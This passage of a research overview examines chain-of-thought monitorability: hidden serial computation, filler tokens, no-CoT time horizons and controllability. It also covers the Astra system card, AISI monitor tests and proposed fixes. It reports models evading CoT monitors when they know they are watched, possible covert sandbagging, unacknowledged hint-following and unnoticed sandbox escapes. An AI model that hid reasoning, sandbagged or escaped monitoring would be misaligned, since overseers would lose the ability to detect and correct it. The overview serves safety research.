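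OpenAI has therefore confirmed one comparison of depth, but the evidence for looping comes mainly from reporting. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of looping, and that OpenAI referred back to his statement when asked for details. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm its use, but none of the Pachocki remarks quoted in the article mentions loops. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Sheffield and colleagues write only that, according to some reporting, Astra may be a looped transformer.

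Pachocki's figure is somewhat reassuring because, if it covers every hidden path, Astra cannot be reasoning in vectors for thousands of steps, as a large version of COCONUT could. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, explained how it measures depth, or said whether any loops share a cache. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate open-weight models have been getting deeper, even a doubling would normally take three to four years.

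Raschka is less worried about looping. In his note *openai astra looped transformers*, he argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought. Looping may let the model write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making the model larger. His argument is right for a fixed number of ordinary loops, since extra layers pose much the same problem for a monitor whether they are new or reused. It is less reassuring about future models, because adding loops is easier than building a model with many times more layers.

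### What a depth bound leaves open

Depth counts arithmetic operations, not reasoning steps. One layer of Gemma 3 1B takes 169 operations, many of them spent adding up long lists of numbers. A bound of 4,490 therefore doesn't mean that the model can make thousands of deductions internally. Much larger models failed when Greenblatt asked them to combine four facts without writing anything down.

A bound also describes only what a design allows, and a model may not have learned to use all of it. MBaert estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can handle problems about seven times as long as GPT-4 can, although OpenAI puts the two models' depths within a factor of two. Better training might explain this, or OpenAI's measure of depth might leave something out, but in either case the stated depth would have been a poor guide to Astra's ability.

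Some serial computation is harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because it repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers. It does this twice in each of its 61 layers, taking about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each table has only 16 numbers, and the procedure uses no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to paths that involve very little computation.

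Parallel work hardly affects the bound. Fifty dots can improve a model's answers while leaving its serial depth almost unchanged. Many copies of a model could exchange vectors instead of text and do far more hidden work than one copy, even if the longest chain of steps didn't get longer. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the total computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

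Finally, a low bound means that a model must write something down during a long enough computation, but the text may not explain that computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A monitor can read both drafts and see that the model changed its answer, but can't tell why.

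## What hidden computation means for monitoring

When a computation is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write part of it down. CoT monitoring makes use of this by having a person or, more often, another language model read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a coding test. This method cannot detect anything the model works out at a row of dots, or between one written token and the next, unless it also affects the text.

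### The case for reading a chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The case depends on two claims. The necessity claim is that a hard enough task forces a transformer to write out some of its reasoning, because it can do only so many dependent steps before it has to write something. The propensity claim is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it.

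When a task is too long for a single forward pass, a model has to write out its reasoning. This need follows from the architecture, so it is hard to lose by accident. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but they acquire that habit in training, and further training can change it.

Korbak and colleagues recommended CoT monitoring as an addition to other safety methods and warned that it could be fragile. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak listed four threats to such monitoring. Models could drift away from readable English. Developers could train directly on the reasoning, or change it indirectly by training on something else. New model designs could reason in vectors instead of text.

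In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues developed the necessity claim further, arguing that monitoring works best when a model can't do the task without written reasoning. If so, it matters less that models sometimes leave things out of their written reasoning on easy tasks.

Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question that points to a particular answer, then checking whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. A simple hint might name the answer, while a complex one might give a calculation that leads to it. Arav Dhoot repeated the work of Emmons and colleagues with 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them much more often than a baseline rate, but did so with hints that required computation at close to that rate.

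This is good evidence that models mostly leave out reasoning they don't need to write. But which hints count as simple depends on the model, because a calculation that one model has to write out may fit into a single forward pass of its successor.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Filler experiments show that a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful, but a monitor may not need it to be faithful. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell specific things about a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought that leaves out how the model added two numbers may still reveal that the model intends to delete someone's files.

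To compare models, researchers need a score. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets, along with code for a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but scores zero, because its specificity is zero.

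OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than checking only what the model does and says. It also found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model may be about as capable and easier to monitor, but the extra text makes it more expensive to run.

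### What filler changes

Filler tokens show that a model's output can leave out computation the model performed. When DeepSeek V3 recalled two atomic numbers at the dots and then added them, a monitor reading the output would have seen only the dots and the sum, and could not have recovered the two numbers from that text.

The necessity claim still holds, because dots add almost no serial depth. On Greenblatt's four-fact questions, every model did about as well as guessing, even with filler. The gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning. When Aichberger and Hochreiter trained their largest model to use blank positions, those positions improved its school mathematics less than half as much as written reasoning did.

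Filler is a bigger problem for the propensity claim. If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can read that reasoning only when the model writes it out anyway. On the easy questions that Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a monitor that relied on the text would often have been late to detect the model's answer.

How much this matters in practice depends on how hard a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. If they can only add two recalled numbers, little of importance can stay hidden, but they may be able to do much more.

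### The no-CoT time horizon

One answer is Greenblatt's time horizon, measured without written reasoning: the time a strong student needs for problems that the model solves half the time. One way to estimate this no-CoT time horizon is to fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a student needs, p(t) is the chance that the model solves the problem, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as problems get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon.

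The model's success rate falls gradually as problems get longer, so the horizon is not a sharp limit. If h is 40 minutes and b is 1, the model would solve 80% of problems that take a student ten minutes, a third of those that take 80 minutes, and a tenth of those that take six hours. A harmful task beyond the horizon would therefore usually require written reasoning, but not always.

The latest figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2 findings. None of the models the institute had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

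That is an increase of about 2.7 doublings, compared with about 0.4 from repeated questions or filler in Greenblatt's experiments. The change from one generation of models to the next was therefore much larger than any gain so far from meaningless tokens.

The 40-minute figure is uncertain. AISI's estimate in September was about 30 minutes, and the institute warned that it might be too high because the training data might have included the test problems or very similar ones. A model can recall a memorised answer without any reasoning. Both figures are estimates of how long students would take on mathematics problems, and a model might do better or worse at planning a cyberattack without written reasoning.

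Outsiders can't easily check the result. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the model's release, points out that OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, November 2026) examines what makes models harder to monitor. It measures two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how much a model can do without written reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well it can change its reasoning text when told to.

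They looked at four stages or features of a model's development:

| What changes | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | No-CoT capability |
| Some changes of architecture | No-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability |
| Training on text that models wrote | CoT controllability |

Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure captures monitorability perfectly, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

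Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and most of pretraining is spent trying to reduce it.

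In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts each token after one forward pass and cannot stop to write notes. When a textbook gives the result of a calculation but skips the steps, the model has to do those steps internally to predict the result. Training that improves such predictions therefore plausibly improves unwritten reasoning, which a monitor can't read.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) compiles evidence that the perplexity of a base model (one that has only been pretrained) correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. According to the post, architectural changes can increase this ability further.

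A correlation across models does not establish the cause alone, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and differ in other ways. The timing of OpenAI's progress is consistent with a causal link, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's published figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Astra, with its long time horizon, appeared during that improvement.

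The perplexity figures also have problems. Perplexity depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The company also acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Control over the reasoning text

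Controllability matters because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) measures controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

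Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was not yet a major risk, but called the test a "canary" that could give early warning, and promised to report results for future models.

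The warning came six months later. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied with 60.9% of such instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

The evidence on reinforcement learning has also become less reassuring. In March OpenAI reported that a small open-weight model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on math problems. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models easier to monitor. But by November OpenAI's researchers had reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

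These findings can all be correct, because the effect seems to depend on how the model is trained. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, allowing longer contexts during training could reduce the gain in monitorability even while it improved performance. Training on very hard problems produced almost no gain, and monitorability was consistently lower on harder test problems. A result from a small model trained briefly on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model.

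### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes much of the card. OpenAI tested three monitors that read different material:

| Monitor | What it reads besides the model's input | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The chain of thought | Caught less than with earlier models |
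| Action-only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Worked better than with earlier models |
| Full-context | All of these | Still reliable, according to Korbak |

Part of the decline in monitorability is due to Astra using fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, which gives a CoT-only monitor less to read. Monitorability remained almost perfect on some tests and dropped most on those that involved destructive actions, sabotage or health questions.

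OpenAI also ran tests that gave Astra a reason to avoid detection. In some of these, learning that it was being watched was enough to make Astra evade CoT-only monitors, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not do. Another test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". That would undermine release decisions as well as monitoring, because developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release.

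Other results were more encouraging for monitoring. When researchers asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem without being detected, the full-context monitor detected it every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought.

This again relies on the necessity argument, which has a gap. According to the commentary, even if a harmful task requires written reasoning, that reasoning may not reveal the task's purpose. The monitor in the mathematics test also had information about what kind of task to look for, which a monitor in everyday use would often lack.

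The cause is also disputed. Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct training on the reasoning text. The commentary argues that the decline is too large for that. Its author would have expected a no-CoT time horizon of five to nine minutes from Astra's general ability, and suspects that something else contributed, possibly the reported looping.

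The November study is consistent with both explanations, since it found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes each improve reasoning without text. It would be more worrying if Korbak is right, because developers can reverse a design decision but are unlikely to give up intelligence for the sake of monitoring.

OpenAI says Astra is also its best-aligned model, meaning the least inclined to misbehave. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggested that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. But some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from monitoring its chain of thought, and that evidence is weaker if the chain of thought reveals less.

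According to the system card, if future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects soon to have "significantly reduced confidence" that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### AISI's tests of monitors

AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used interviews with 25 experts to describe how monitoring might weaken. The institute then tracked the relevant properties when it tested new models. Its December 2 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

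Besides the time horizon, AISI measured whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI likewise found in March that models control their reasoning less well as it gets longer. The models AISI tested were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use.

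AISI also tested a monitor that reads only actions, since actions are what remain when the reasoning reveals nothing. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, reached 32%.

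The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs there. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. When escaping took the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

That last result resembles the necessity argument, applied to actions. Longer and more complicated tasks leave more evidence in text or behaviour than short ones do, so a monitor has more chances to notice it.

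OpenAI found that action-only monitors improved with Astra, while AISI found that they missed more with Mythos 5.2. The results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and monitors all differed, but they show that a developer can't assume action monitoring will make up for weaker CoT monitoring. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

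### Reporting depth and testing before release

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-wrote the paper, but as Constantin points out, they were on opposite sides of the argument about Astra a year later. They had agreed that monitorability should be protected, but this had not settled how to measure it.

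Developers could publish a model's opaque serial depth, which they can calculate from the design before training. This would reveal changes such as a large increase in looping, which outsiders otherwise have to infer from leaks. But depth is a poor measure of ability. Two models with identical designs have the same depth, yet if one has much lower perplexity, it will probably do more without writing anything down.

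Testing what a model can do without a chain of thought is more direct. draganover asks all leading developers to publish how their models' no-CoT time horizons relate to perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, a developer could estimate a model's horizon as soon as pretraining ends, before deciding how to train it further and use it. Pachocki has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for agreements on the pace of AI development. A limit on perplexity would probably also slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, with the drawback of slowing progress in general.

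The filler experiments suggest that such tests should include filler and repeated questions as well as a plain prompt, because a plain prompt alone can underestimate what a model can do. Testers should also make sure that the model answers immediately, because discarding replies that contain reasoning can leave mostly easy problems, as it did with Opus 4.6. Using new problems would reduce the risk of contamination.

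Testers also need enough time and access. AISI had limited time with Astra before the model's release and could not finish testing it as an agent, so its September assessment relied mainly on mathematics.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Rewarding honest reasoning can backfire. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but keep cheating. OpenAI therefore tries not to put direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its leading models.

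Developers can also train against a model's chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company.

Even hiding the reasoning from the training signal is not a complete solution, because training on the final output alone can still affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. And since each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Two countermeasures tested in the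 paper gave a better combination of monitorability and performance than ordinary training.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding something other than good behaviour. Their method adds a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's own output Y. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If the reasoning says nothing about the output, the two are equal and the reward is zero. The method needs no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

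Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

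This is the most promising result on training so far, but a trace can be informative about the output without showing how the model reached it. A model would score well even if it settled on an answer in its first forward pass and then wrote that answer in the trace. Such a trace may be enough for a monitor that only has to predict a harmful action, but it would not help someone who wants to know why the model chose that action. No one has shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra.

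A different proposal, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, would limit the hidden computation itself by teaching a model to end its forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. With less computation available inside its layers, the model might have to write out more of its reasoning. This could strongly affect filler, since the next dot in a row of dots is very easy to predict. It would probably also reduce accuracy somewhat wherever the hidden work was useful. So far the idea is only a proposal, with collaborators still being sought.

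### Reading activations

If the computation doesn't appear in the text, a monitor can look for it in the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute. Brauer and colleagues recovered most of the intermediate values from the activations at filler positions, without knowing the values in advance. Their method needs access to the model's internals, so for most leading models only the developer could use it.

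Developers have begun to monitor activations. In September, *Astra is hard to monitor* said that OpenAI had no promising alternative to reading chains of thought. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes were the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. In the later layers, a model reviews the monitored agent's behaviour, another agent investigates further and an automated investigation follows, and people respond to the findings.

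Probes suit the first layer because they take very little computation, so a developer can run them on everything. But developers must train them on examples of what they should detect. A deception probe trained on staged examples may miss real deception, and developers have few confirmed real cases to test it on. Training a model against its own probes could also teach it to change its vectors, much as training against a CoT monitor can change the text.

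According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. But until developers have checked activation monitors against more real cases, it makes sense to use them alongside CoT monitoring rather than in place of it.
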